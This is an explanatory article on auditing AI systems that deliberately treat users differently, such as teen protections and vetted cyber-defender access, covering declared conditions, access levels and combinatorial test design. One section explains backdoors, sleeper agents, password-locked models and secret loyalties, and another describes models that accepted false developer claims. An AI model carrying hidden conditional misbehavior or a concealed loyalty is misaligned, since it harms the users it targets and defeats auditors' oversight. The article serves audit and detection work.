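# Auditing AI Systems That Treat Users Differently by Design

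## What it means for an AI system to treat users differently on purpose

Some AI systems are designed to answer the same question differently depending on who asks. A chatbot company may write rules that give verified professionals help the general public does not get, or that set stricter limits for minors than for adults. Auditing such a system means checking, usually from outside the company, whether those rules alone account for the differences in how it treats people. Much of the usual method of testing for unequal treatment does not work here, because most of that testing counts any difference in how two users are treated as a defect.

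An AI system can give different users different answers to the same prompt, and all of those answers can be right. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a working exploit, with documentation, for a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An ordinary account received a refusal and an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. An account that OpenAI had vetted as belonging to a security defender received a deliberately vulnerable server, the exploit to run against it and a write-up. The example includes no answer for a teenager, but OpenAI's rules mostly determine what it should be. Individuals must be at least 18 to join the vetting program, so even a gifted sixteen-year-old would get the refusal. The guidance in OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*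 also calls for extra care with dangerous activities, which could reasonably make the substitute help more guarded.

### How the system comes to know who is asking

An identity signal is any information a system has about who the user is. It can be verified, stated, remembered or inferred, and a system may get the same attribute in several of these ways at once. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes how this happens with age. A date of birth entered at sign-up is a stated signal. Persona, an outside company, can verify age by checking a selfie or a government ID. A prediction system also infers age from information such as the topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. These signals can conflict. A user who gave an adult's date of birth can still be moved to the teen version because of the prediction, even after a period with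 an adult account, because the prediction changes over time. Once Persona has verified a user's age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

A remembered signal comes from earlier sessions. The experiments in *Tailored to you* (2026) put summaries of past conversations into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. This makes testing harder because an account with a history carries signals that nobody typed in the current session.

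Models also make inferences about users internally, without a separate prediction system. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the color of a football, where the American spelling "color" suggests a brown ball and the British "colour" suggests a black and white one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was given a message about lifting heavy weights at the gym and made to predict the user's gender. The paper traces the internal units that led the model to predict "male", although the message had not mentioned gender.

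A language model can apparently address someone as its developer and still treat them like any other user. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes exchanges in which models came to accept an unproven claim about who the user was. One of them, Llama 3.2, then claimed direct access to its own training data and deployment infrastructure. Yet the paper reports no change in what the models would authorize. Part of that evidence is the models' own answers about what developer status would change, which is weaker than observing how they act. Even so, a tester who gets a model to address them as its developer has not yet shown that the claimed identity affects what the model will do.

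### Where the condition can sit

Several parts of an AI system can apply a rule about users. An output filter, often a small classifier model, blocks or passes the main model's text, and similar filters screen incoming requests. A router chooses which model or version of the product receives the request. For example, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT automatically places users in a separate version if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. A developer can also write the rule into the system prompt as plain text, or train a separate model and offer it only to approved users, as with the security model in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

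Finally, the condition can sit in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of a single model that serves everybody. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) uses a simple setup in which software puts a line with the employee's position before each query, and the model learns to grant or deny the request accordingly. Users cannot edit that line, but they can type an imitation of it, and the paper tests such attempts because the model receives both the real line and the fake one as text. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) compares a single model with built-in permissions against an earlier design that keeps one sub-model per permission and calls whichever fits the user. The single model's accuracy on material that the user had no right to fell to nearly zero on every dataset, so weights can enforce such a rule quite reliably.

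The location matters because the same refusal can come from different places. In the React example, the ordinary user might see either a notice that the chat had been flagged or a refusal written by the model. The notice hides whatever the model would have written, an effect that testers call masking. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of advanced hacking requests, and 2.0% when the system-level guardrails were lifted for approved defenders. A separately trained model completed 95.0%. Training therefore accounted for nearly all of the intended difference on those requests, though OpenAI chose difficult requests, and the guardrails may matter far more for milder ones.

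### From equal treatment to permitted difference

Let x be a prompt and u a user, meaning the signals that reach the system rather than the person behind them. For example, OpenAI's system treats an approved defender who forgets to switch on the special access as an ordinary user. B(x,u) is how the system behaves when u sends x. It is strictly a distribution over answers, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. P(x,u) is what the written policy permits for that prompt and user.

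An ordinary invariance test checks whether B(x,u) = B(x,v) for two users u and v who differ in something that should not matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea from software testing and applies it to language models by changing a place name or adding a typo, then checking whether the output changes when it should not. An advantage of this test is that it needs no answer key. The paper also describes a directional expectation test, in which the output should change in a certain way. An audit of user rules is closer to this second test, with P supplying the direction. The auditor checks whether the difference between B(x,u) and B(x,v) is the one that P allows.

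Treating users equally is no longer enough to pass. If the teenager and the vetted defender both receive the exploit, the system passes the invariance test but breaks the policy. Checking that each answer on its own falls within P is not enough either. Suppose two vetted defenders both get a working exploit and a patch, but the one who works for a particular company regularly gets a patch with a subtle hole in it. A reviewer might accept either answer alone, and only comparing them reveals a difference that P does not provide for. So the equality test still applies in full where P(x,u) and P(x,v) are the same, and where they differ it still applies to everything the rule does not cover. For example, a rule about exploits allows the system to vary its willingness to write attack code, but not its honesty.

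A declared condition is a written rule that an AI system's behavior should change in a stated way for a stated kind of user. Any other dependence on the user is an undeclared condition, whatever its cause, and many of these arise without anyone designing them. For example, *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3's accuracy on the same question shifted with the identity of the user asking it, although the model's internal knowledge stayed intact. The worst case is hidden conditional misbehavior, which is harm that appears only for some users or situations and that the system or its maker conceals.

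Measurement alone cannot distinguish these. Jin and colleagues define an effect of user background much as above, as a difference between the answer distributions for two backgrounds, and they state explicitly that such an effect is not good or bad by definition. They count adapting to a user's dialect as good for the user, and giving worse educational help to people from some socioeconomic backgrounds as bad. They consider tailoring answers to people who believe misinformation mixed, because it pleases the user but harms society. An auditor therefore needs a separate standard. P is the obvious candidate, though it may be imperfect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's written account of how its models should behave, says that the public version may omit details and that production models do not yet fully reflect it. OpenAI therefore acknowledges that B and P differ, whether or not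 there is any misconduct.

The number of cases also grows. A user's age can be stated, verified or inferred, and each of these routes can give "adult", "minor" or nothing. That makes 27 combinations, or 15 if the system makes no prediction for verified accounts. With three levels of professional standing and ten countries, there are 450 user profiles for every prompt. An invariance test can compare 449 of them with a single reference profile, and the result should be the same each time. Under a policy, the auditor must first work out what P prescribes for each of the 450, including those for which two rules conflict. Comparing every profile with every other would take 101,025 pairs. Jin and colleagues divide their significance threshold by the number of pairs, a standard guard against chance findings. With this many pairs, a threshold of 0.05 would fall to about one in two million.

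### What an auditor can reach

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that an organization's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Unlike an evaluation, which may only measure something, an audit needs a claim to judge the evidence against, and here that claim is P.

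With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places grey-box access between them. It includes system prompts, logs and the configuration that connects the system's parts, but not the weights. For user rules, grey-box access deserves more attention than it tends to get, because it covers both routing and system prompts. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation and internal test results. An auditor would find unpublished parts of P there.

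When a system's behavior depends on the user, a black-box auditor can observe B(x,u) only for a user u that they can become. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may give systems with fewer guardrails only to certain customers, in which case tests of the public product reveal little about those systems.

How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on what the audit is meant to find. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with different resources. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor was estimating the gap in a model's predictions between two groups. Access was decisive when the auditor was trying to catch a developer who had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. Both tests used small classifiers, so applying the results to a chatbot involves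 some guesswork. They do fit the intuition that an outsider will find it harder to prove concealment than to measure differences.

### Why finding a switch does not show misconduct

A backdoor is a behavior built into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Attackers typically plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data. A sleeper agent is a backdoored model that behaves well in training and testing but badly under some condition of deployment. Researchers have built such models and found that the backdoor can survive safety training. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it.

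*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's answer as U(x) if A(T,x) = 1 and f(x) otherwise, where f is the normal model, T the trigger, A the check for whether the trigger is present, and U the behavior it switches on. The same formula describes OpenAI's rule about exploits if the condition is that the user is a vetted defender. In one of the paper's tasks, a marker in the system prompt unlocks privileged answers where the model would otherwise give a disclaimer or a referral. The researchers train this behavior much as an attacker would, by mixing ordinary examples with triggered ones. The employee's position in the role-aware models works the same way, so a backdoor detector could correctly flag it even though there was no wrongdoing.

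Li and colleagues hold that intent and governance determine whether such a mechanism is a threat or a safety feature. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which studies models that hide a capability until the prompt contains a password, draws a similar distinction: in a backdoored model, a malicious actor has covertly inserted the trigger to produce behavior that the developer did not intend. It works well enough for outside attackers but fails when the developer has something to hide. The developer could have intended a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. A more useful test for an auditor is whether both the condition and the behavior are declared in a written rule.

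Whether the trigger is secret is also a poor guide. Li and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent, yet their framework also relies on secret keys. An access code has to be secret to protect anything, but a company can still publish the rule.

A switch can match the policy and still have effects that no rule mentions. The signal that unlocks exploit-writing for a vetted defender could also turn on a second behavior, for the same people and at the same time. A tester who found the switch, checked it against P and moved on would miss that second behavior.

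## Writing down which differences are intended

If a written policy covers only what a switch should change, a tester is likely to miss a second behavior that the switch also triggers. OpenAI's published rules often don't say what should stay the same. They are scattered across product announcements, help pages, the Model Spec and system cards (the reports a developer publishes on a model's tests), and the company wrote many of them to inform customers and parents rather than testers.

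An auditor starts by turning this text into a list of declared conditions, precise enough that a stranger could test whether the system breaks any of them. Each entry should state the identity signal, which behaviors may change, in what direction and by how much, which behaviors must stay the same for everyone, how the system should treat users whose identity is uncertain, and what the company tells the user.

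### From policy text to entries

The rule on who gets ChatGPT for Teens relies on two signals, the age a user states and OpenAI's estimate of it. It should become two entries, because either signal could fail while the other works. Whoever writes the first entry also has to decide what counts as stating an age. In the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, testers registered accounts as adults and then told the chatbot they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. The system broke the stated-age rule if "state" covers anything a user types. If it covers only the age given at sign-up, the system followed that rule and only the estimate failed.

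The auditor also has to decide whether a rule permits a difference or requires one. OpenAI tells approved security defenders to expect fewer refusals from its filters. If R(x,u) is the probability that the system refuses prompt x from user u, this rule amounts to R(x, defender) ≤ R(x, ordinary user) for defensive security work. The system can refuse one defender without violating it. The ban on romantic language with teenagers is a requirement, so a single clear instance is a violation.

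Policy documents leave out what must stay the same across users more often than any other part. For teenagers, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) offers a starting point by stating that the Model Spec's general principles continue to apply to adults and teens alike, which should include honesty. But a policy should not require the same help for everyone, because ChatGPT for Teens can steer a student who wants a quick answer to an algebra problem toward hints and guiding questions. Those hints may stop short of the solution as long as they don't lead to a wrong one.

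Both sets of rules apply the stricter treatment when the system is unsure who the user is. OpenAI gives the under-18 experience to anyone whose age it cannot establish with confidence, and an account without security approval gets the standard safeguards. Entries can also conflict. The first of OpenAI's four commitments on teenagers is to put their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, which settles at least some of those conflicts.

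Some conditions involve more than one user. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares teen and adult defaults feature by feature, includes a rule for the video app Sora that adults cannot start direct messages with teens. An auditor needs at least two accounts, one adult and one teen, to test that rule.

The entry below covers the middle level of Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's program for vetting security defenders, as the company described it in May 2026. The last column shows which parts OpenAI wrote and which an auditor would have to supply.

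| Part of the entry | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | An account that OpenAI has vetted and approved for Trusted Access | OpenAI's text |
| Behaviors that may change | Filter refusals on defensive work such as vulnerability triage, malware analysis and patch validation | OpenAI's text |
| Direction and limit | Fewer refusals than for an ordinary account. Safeguards still block credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems | OpenAI's text |
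| Behaviors that must stay the same | Factual accuracy, honesty about what code does, the quality of code and patches, and everything outside security work | Auditor's proposal, for OpenAI to confirm |
| Uncertain identity | The standard safeguards apply | Auditor's inference from the default level |
| What OpenAI tells the user | A flagged chat brings a notice with a link to apply. A refusal by the model brings an offer of safer help | OpenAI's published example |

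The notice in the last row tells ordinary users that others can get authorization for this work, but the refusal in OpenAI's example does not mention the program. A user who receives that refusal has no way of knowing that the answer depends on who asks.

The limit is hard to test because whether a target counts as a "third-party system" depends on who owns it. In a follow-up example, OpenAI asks the model to try the exploit on a live web domain by running a harmless command there, but doesn't state who owns the domain. The model at the Trusted Access level declined and offered a plan for checking systems that the user's organization owns. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a more permissive model for specialized work, built the attack workflow and tried it on a local test server. A tester would need versions of the prompt in which the user owns the domain, does not own it, or doesn't say who owns it, and the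 entry should specify which of these requests the system should help with.

### Lifting a filter and training a separate model

In August 2026 OpenAI divided access for defenders into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue provides the general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, without the system-level guardrails that screen security requests. Daybreak Red provides GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less and do better at some specialized tasks. As reported earlier, Sol completed 1.5% of requests with its guardrails on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, completed 57.3%. The requests cover exploit chains, authentication bypass and similar work, and a request counts as completed if the model responded instead of refusing, whether or not its exploit worked.

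These rates do not show how much the filter matters. Sol refuses about 98% of these requests by itself, so lifting the filter mostly exposes the model's own refusals. The filter might have stopped nearly all the same requests if the model had not refused them. Finding out would take a fourth measurement, of GPT‑5.6‑Cyber behind the ordinary guardrails, which OpenAI's comparison does not include. If about 2% of requests were answered in that setup, either layer alone would be enough to keep the general public from this help. If about 90% were answered, the model's training would be providing almost all of the protection.

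Blue and Red therefore need separate entries on the list, with very different expectations. If Sol refuses 98% of a Blue customer's advanced requests, that is not a fault, since OpenAI states that Sol will still refuse highly dual-use prompts. The behavior that should stay the same also differs between Blue and Red. Blue uses the same weights that everyone else gets, so a Blue customer and an ordinary one should receive answers of the same quality to a request that no filter would stop. Red uses different weights, and retraining can cause unintended changes.

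OpenAI's results already include an example of this. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but it scored lower on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities in code, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. No rule provides for giving approved defenders less detailed reports, so this difference is an undeclared condition, although OpenAI published the result itself and there is no reason to suspect it was deliberate. A deliberate difference could be hidden in the same way, so report quality belongs among the constants for Red.

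An entry for Red also needs a date and a model version. OpenAI's developer page, *Daybreak Red*, describes the name as an alias that points to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber by default. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT‑6 Cyber. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that a select group of Red customers got it first and the rest were due to follow over the coming weeks. In the meantime, two customers with the same approval could get different models, and a tester without the release schedule might take that for favoritism. The launch also added an identity signal, since API requests must by default come from approved networks.

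The newer figures that Riley gives measure whether the model stays within its limit, so they do not update the completion rates. OpenAI gave GPT‑6 Cyber a difficult hacking assignment surrounded by supporting services that were deliberately easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. Without safety instructions, the model committed violations in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. An audit should include both kinds of measurement, because a model that agreed to everything would have a perfect completion rate but no limit. OpenAI describes the new model as staying within the scope that researchers set, so the customer now defines part of the limit, and a tester has to specify a scope before testing for violations.

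### Rules for teenagers

The Under-18 Principles, which OpenAI added to its Model Spec in December 2025, cover users aged 13 to 17. Besides putting safety first, they commit the company to encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of support, being transparent, and treating "teens like teens", which OpenAI explains as neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. These commitments are too general to convert into entries, unlike the more specific rules. Teenagers should get stronger guardrails and safer alternatives when conversations become risky, and ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or crisis resources when danger is imminent. By August 2026 OpenAI had added that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The updated text also rules out first-person sexual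 or violent roleplay, even when it is not graphic. The roleplay rule is nearly ideal for testing because a reader of a transcript can usually tell whether the model broke it.

OpenAI published its first under-18 evaluations in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT. The company used some of its most challenging examples from real use, including adversarial ones, to score how well each model kept to the teen standards, with higher scores being better.

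| Category | GPT‑5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT‑5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods, services and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |

The largest rise, 17 points, is for eating disorders, but OpenAI's commentary highlights age-restricted goods and sexual content instead. OpenAI then describes performance as broadly comparable to the earlier models, with no statistically significant differences, which is odd given a rise that large. If each prompt counts as an independent pass or fail, a 17-point rise would be non-significant on a conventional test only if the set had about fifty prompts or fewer. The table doesn't give sample sizes, so the set may have been that small, or OpenAI may have meant other categories.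 OpenAI also warns that the scores do not estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

Even with larger samples, the table could not show that ChatGPT treats teenagers differently from adults, because it compares different models on the same kind of user. A matched pair instead compares different users while keeping the model and prompt the same. GPT‑5.6 Sol would produce the same 0.808 whether it had become more careful about eating disorders only with teenagers, as the rule intends, or with everyone. In the second case, the policy for adults would have changed without anyone declaring it.

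The same system card also reports general scores for disallowed content, but they aren't directly comparable with the teen scores because the two tests have different prompts and different pass marks. Sol scored 0.765 on gore in the general test and 0.872 in the teen test. Either difference between the tests could explain that gap, so it may not mean that teenagers are better protected. OpenAI also ran the general tests without system-level safeguards, which are part of what it promises teenagers.

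For a proper comparison, the auditor would send the same prompts from an adult account and a teen account and grade both sets of answers against both standards. OpenAI's table gives one of the four resulting scores, 0.808 for teen answers against the teen standard. If adult answers also scored 0.808 against that standard, the age rule would be making no measurable difference on that topic. Grading adult answers against the adult standard would check that adults still get what they should under their own rules, and grading teen answers against it would check that teenagers had not lost any general protection. The auditor would also need harmless prompts, such as biology homework about nutrition, because a model could score well on safety by refusing anything that mentions food.

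The standard needs a version number. In August, OpenAI cautioned that policies, graders and datasets change over time, which makes scores from different system cards hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for the October update, again has a section on users under 18, but its heading now refers to safe completions instead of disallowed content, as it did in August.

### Declarations too loose to test

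OpenAI promises parents with linked accounts safety notifications in "limited high-risk situations". Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of history on sensitive topics. The institute infers that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. If so, no parent would guess this condition from the announcement, though OpenAI could reply that "limited" allows for it.

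Before testing, the auditor can write down the narrowest and broadest reasonable readings of such a phrase and ask the developer to choose one. If the developer does not choose, the auditor reports the result under each reading. The result can depend on the wording. For example, the institute found that teenagers can leave Study Hours, the times a parent sets for ChatGPT's tutoring mode, by deleting a short prefix from the message box. Parents would reasonably see that as a failure, but OpenAI promises in its help center only that eligible new chats will start in the tutoring mode, which they did.

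Some rules are hard to test even when carefully worded. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can make the chatbot friendlier and warmer in its settings, but the chatbot must not encourage emotional dependence. Warmth does not necessarily create dependence, and a single answer may not show whether it does. An auditor could count proxies, such as replies that discourage a teenager from talking to friends, but should describe the result as a count of those proxies.

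Developers often have a better definition than the public one because their own tools depend on it. When OpenAI released teen safety policies for other developers to use, it acknowledged that classifiers such as its gpt-oss-safeguard depend on clear definitions of the content they should detect. The under-18 evaluations must also have had grading instructions. Those instructions are probably the closest thing to a testable version of the Under-18 Principles, so an auditor should ask for them before writing a substitute.

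### Whether a developer can declare anything

An obvious objection is that this lets the developer set the standard it is audited against. The developer can add an entry for any difference an auditor finds. It could even declare that customers on its free plan get code with fewer security checks, and the auditor would have to confirm that the system works as declared.

The objection is right that declaring a difference does not make it acceptable, but declaring it does let others check it. Once the free-plan rule is public, customers can leave and a regulator can ask whether it is lawful. Some rules would also be hard to publish. For example, a company that wanted to give its competitors' employees worse patches would presumably not want to disclose that on a help page. The definition of an audit from Brundage and colleagues already allows two separate verdicts, one on whether an organization's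 statements are accurate and one on whether it meets an applicable standard. Differences not on the list need a separate judgment.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's review is an example of the second kind of verdict. The institute applied its own threshold of 95% to five severe harms, and ChatGPT scored below that on three of them after the teen version launched. Across the mental health conditions tested, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted. OpenAI's score for self-harm among teenagers that August was 0.987. These results may be consistent, because a reply can avoid everything OpenAI prohibits and still omit the crisis line that an outside reviewer expects.

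To limit how far a developer can exploit the list, the auditor should finalize and date it before testing, so that an entry added later shows up as an amendment and does not erase the finding. The auditor should also disregard any entry without a limit. "Answers may vary between users for safety reasons" would cover almost any difference, including the patch with a subtle hole in it.

### Rules that have to stay secret

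Some details need to stay private. If OpenAI published the phrases that trigger its security filter, attackers would write around them, and a full account of how the age estimate works would help teenagers get past it. But evasion depends mostly on knowing thresholds and triggers. An attacker gains little from learning that a rule exists, which users it favors and what kind of help it unlocks, so the risk of evasion doesn't justify hiding them. OpenAI discloses all of this in its description of its access levels without explaining how the filters work.

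A reasonable arrangement is a public entry with a sealed annex that the auditor reads in confidence. Before testing starts, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The hash lets the auditor detect whether the company has rewritten the annex to fit the results, but it does not prove that the annex is complete.

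Rules whose existence is secret are much harder to accommodate. Suppose a company gives suspected criminals exploit code that is secretly designed to fail. There is a real security argument for this, since an open refusal would only send them elsewhere. But an outside tester who found the faulty code could not tell whether a rule or sabotage was responsible, and a legitimate researcher whom the system mistook for a criminal would get the same code with no notice and no way to appeal.

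## Choosing which combinations of user attributes to test

The declared conditions list the attributes that should change a system's behavior. The auditor also has to vary attributes that should make no difference, because an undeclared condition could depend on one or several of them. Suppose a chatbot steers free-plan users in Brazil toward one company's products but treats other users properly. A tester who starts with a paying American user and changes only one attribute in each test will miss the bias, because they will never test a free-plan user in Brazil.

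Testing every combination of user attributes would find the problem, but it usually requires too many tests. Software engineers developed combinatorial testing for programs with many settings. It uses a small selection of combinations, and the tester can state exactly what that selection includes.

### Eight attributes and 17,280 users

The method starts from a model of the inputs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines this model as a set of parameters, the possible values of each, and constraints that rule out some combinations. In an audit, the parameters, which testers also call factors, are user attributes. Choosing one value for each attribute gives a test identity. The table below shows an invented example.

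| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Age signal | None; teenage birth date; adult birth date; adult birth date but estimated under 18; verified adult | 5 |
| Professional standing | None; claims in the chat to be a security researcher; approved for Daybreak Blue; approved for Daybreak Red | 4 |
| Country | United States; Germany; India; Brazil | 4 |
| Plan | Free; individual; business; education | 4 |
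| Employer mentioned | None; a competitor of the developer; a government agency | 3 |
| Account history | Empty; everyday topics; sensitive topics | 3 |
| Writing style | Standard English; regional dialect; second-language English | 3 |
| Interface | App; API | 2 |

Multiplying the counts gives 17,280 possible identities. If the auditor sends 200 prompts and samples five responses to each, every identity requires 1,000 responses and the full set requires 17.28 million.

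A covering array is a much smaller set of identities in which every combination of values of any t attributes appears at least once. The number t is its interaction strength. An array of strength 2, called a pairwise array, must contain a Brazilian on each plan, a free-plan user with each kind of account history, and so on for all 340 pairs of values. It can be small because each identity covers 28 of these pairs, one for each pair of attributes.

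The attributes with the most values determine the minimum number of identities. Age and country combine in 5 × 4 = 20 ways, and each identity can have only one of those combinations, so a pairwise array needs at least 20 identities. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 identities, and covering all quadruples takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 320.

Programs that generate these arrays often use more rows than the minimum. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) give array sizes for a phone app with nine settings and 172,800 configurations. Their tool used 29 rows for pairs, 137 for triples and 625 for quadruples, where the minimums are 25, 100 and 400. The last column below applies the same overheads to the eight user attributes, so it is only a rough guide.

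| Strength | Minimum identities | Responses at the minimum | Likely identities in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (pairs) | 20 | 20,000 | about 23 |
| 3 (triples) | 80 | 80,000 | about 110 |
| 4 (quadruples) | 320 | 320,000 | about 500 |
| 8 (everything) | 17,280 | 17,280,000 | 17,280 |

Identities picked at random can miss combinations of attributes that matter. A random identity has a 1/80 chance of matching a given triple from the three largest attributes, such as a verified adult in Brazil on the free plan. Twenty random identities therefore include that triple only about 22% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 240. A pairwise array with twenty rows does little better on such triples, since it can include at most 20 of the 80. But it always includes every pair, whereas twenty random identities miss any given combination of age and country 36% of the time.

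The number of tests grows steeply with the strength t but slowly with the number of attributes. For n attributes with v values each, it is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows an array of six tests that covers all pairs of ten on-off attributes, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. An auditor who is unsure whether to include a two-valued attribute should therefore usually include it.

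### How a generator builds the array

*IPOG*, by Lei, Kacker and colleagues, describes a greedy method, which takes the best step at each point without looking ahead. The method orders the attributes and lists every combination of values for the first t. It then adds the other attributes one at a time. For each new attribute, "horizontal growth" extends every existing row with whichever value covers the most missing combinations. "Vertical growth" then covers any combinations still missing, mostly by adding rows.

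*Pairwise Testing and Beyond* gives a small example with three attributes, two with two values each and one with three. The table below applies this example to users.

| Row | Plan | Interface | Age | Where the row comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free | App | Teen | First two attributes, then horizontal growth |
| 2 | Free | API | Adult | First two attributes, then horizontal growth |
| 3 | Paid | App | Unknown | First two attributes, then horizontal growth |
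| 4 | Paid | API | Teen | First two attributes, then horizontal growth |
| 5 | Paid | App | Adult | Vertical growth |
| 6 | Free | API | Unknown | Vertical growth |

The first four rows contain the four combinations of plan and interface. Adding an age to each covers eight of the twelve pairs that involve age, and the last two rows cover the other four. Six rows is the minimum because age and plan combine in six ways, and each row can cover only one of them.

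The greedy method does not always produce the fewest possible rows. Lei and colleagues' example covers all triples of three two-valued attributes and one three-valued attribute in 14 rows, although the lower bound is 12. Two of those rows contain a "don't care" value, which the tester can set to anything without losing coverage. An auditor could fill these in with the values that seem most likely to cause problems.

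The method is also deterministic, so the same list always produces the same array. This makes an audit easier to repeat, but a developer who knew the list and the tool could predict which users the auditor would pose as. The auditor can prevent this by shuffling the order of the attributes and values before running the generator and keeping that order private until testing ends.

Constraints have to go into the generator from the start, because deleting impossible rows afterwards can remove other combinations that appear nowhere else. In an example from the NIST tutorial, two rows pair Internet Explorer with operating systems that cannot run it, and deleting them would also remove the only test of Linux with one of the network protocols. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest pairwise array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no fast method is known for large cases.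 This seldom matters to an auditor, who can tolerate a few extra rows.

Only combinations that cannot occur should count as constraints. OpenAI admits only adults to its security program, so the auditor can exclude teenage birth dates with either Daybreak approval. That leaves 15,552 identities and lowers the minimum for quadruples to 288, but the minimums for pairs and triples stay at 20 and 80 because age, country and plan still combine freely. The auditor should still include approved defenders whom the age estimate mistakes for teenagers. OpenAI presumably doesn't want such accounts to exist, but an error could create one, and two rules would then conflict.

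### How many attributes a fault involves

A pairwise array includes every combination of two attributes that could trigger a fault. Whether that is enough depends on how many attributes faults usually involve. NIST began studying this in 1999. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier data on medical devices, a web browser and a web server. For each failure, they counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger it. The NIST tutorial later added data on network security software. The figures below are the percentages of failures that required no more than the given number of conditions.

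| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

According to NIST's interaction rule, one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. If no fault in a system needed more than t factors, testing every combination of values for every set of t factors would be as effective as exhaustive testing. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of 4 to 6 factors for strong assurance, but warns that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

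The rule is an observed pattern based on incomplete data, since only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. Later evidence also conflicts with it. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that, in train-control software, tests of all pairs found 52% of injected faults on average, and tests of all quadruples found only 60%. Injected faults may not resemble the ones programmers make, but the result is far below the near-100% in the NIST table.

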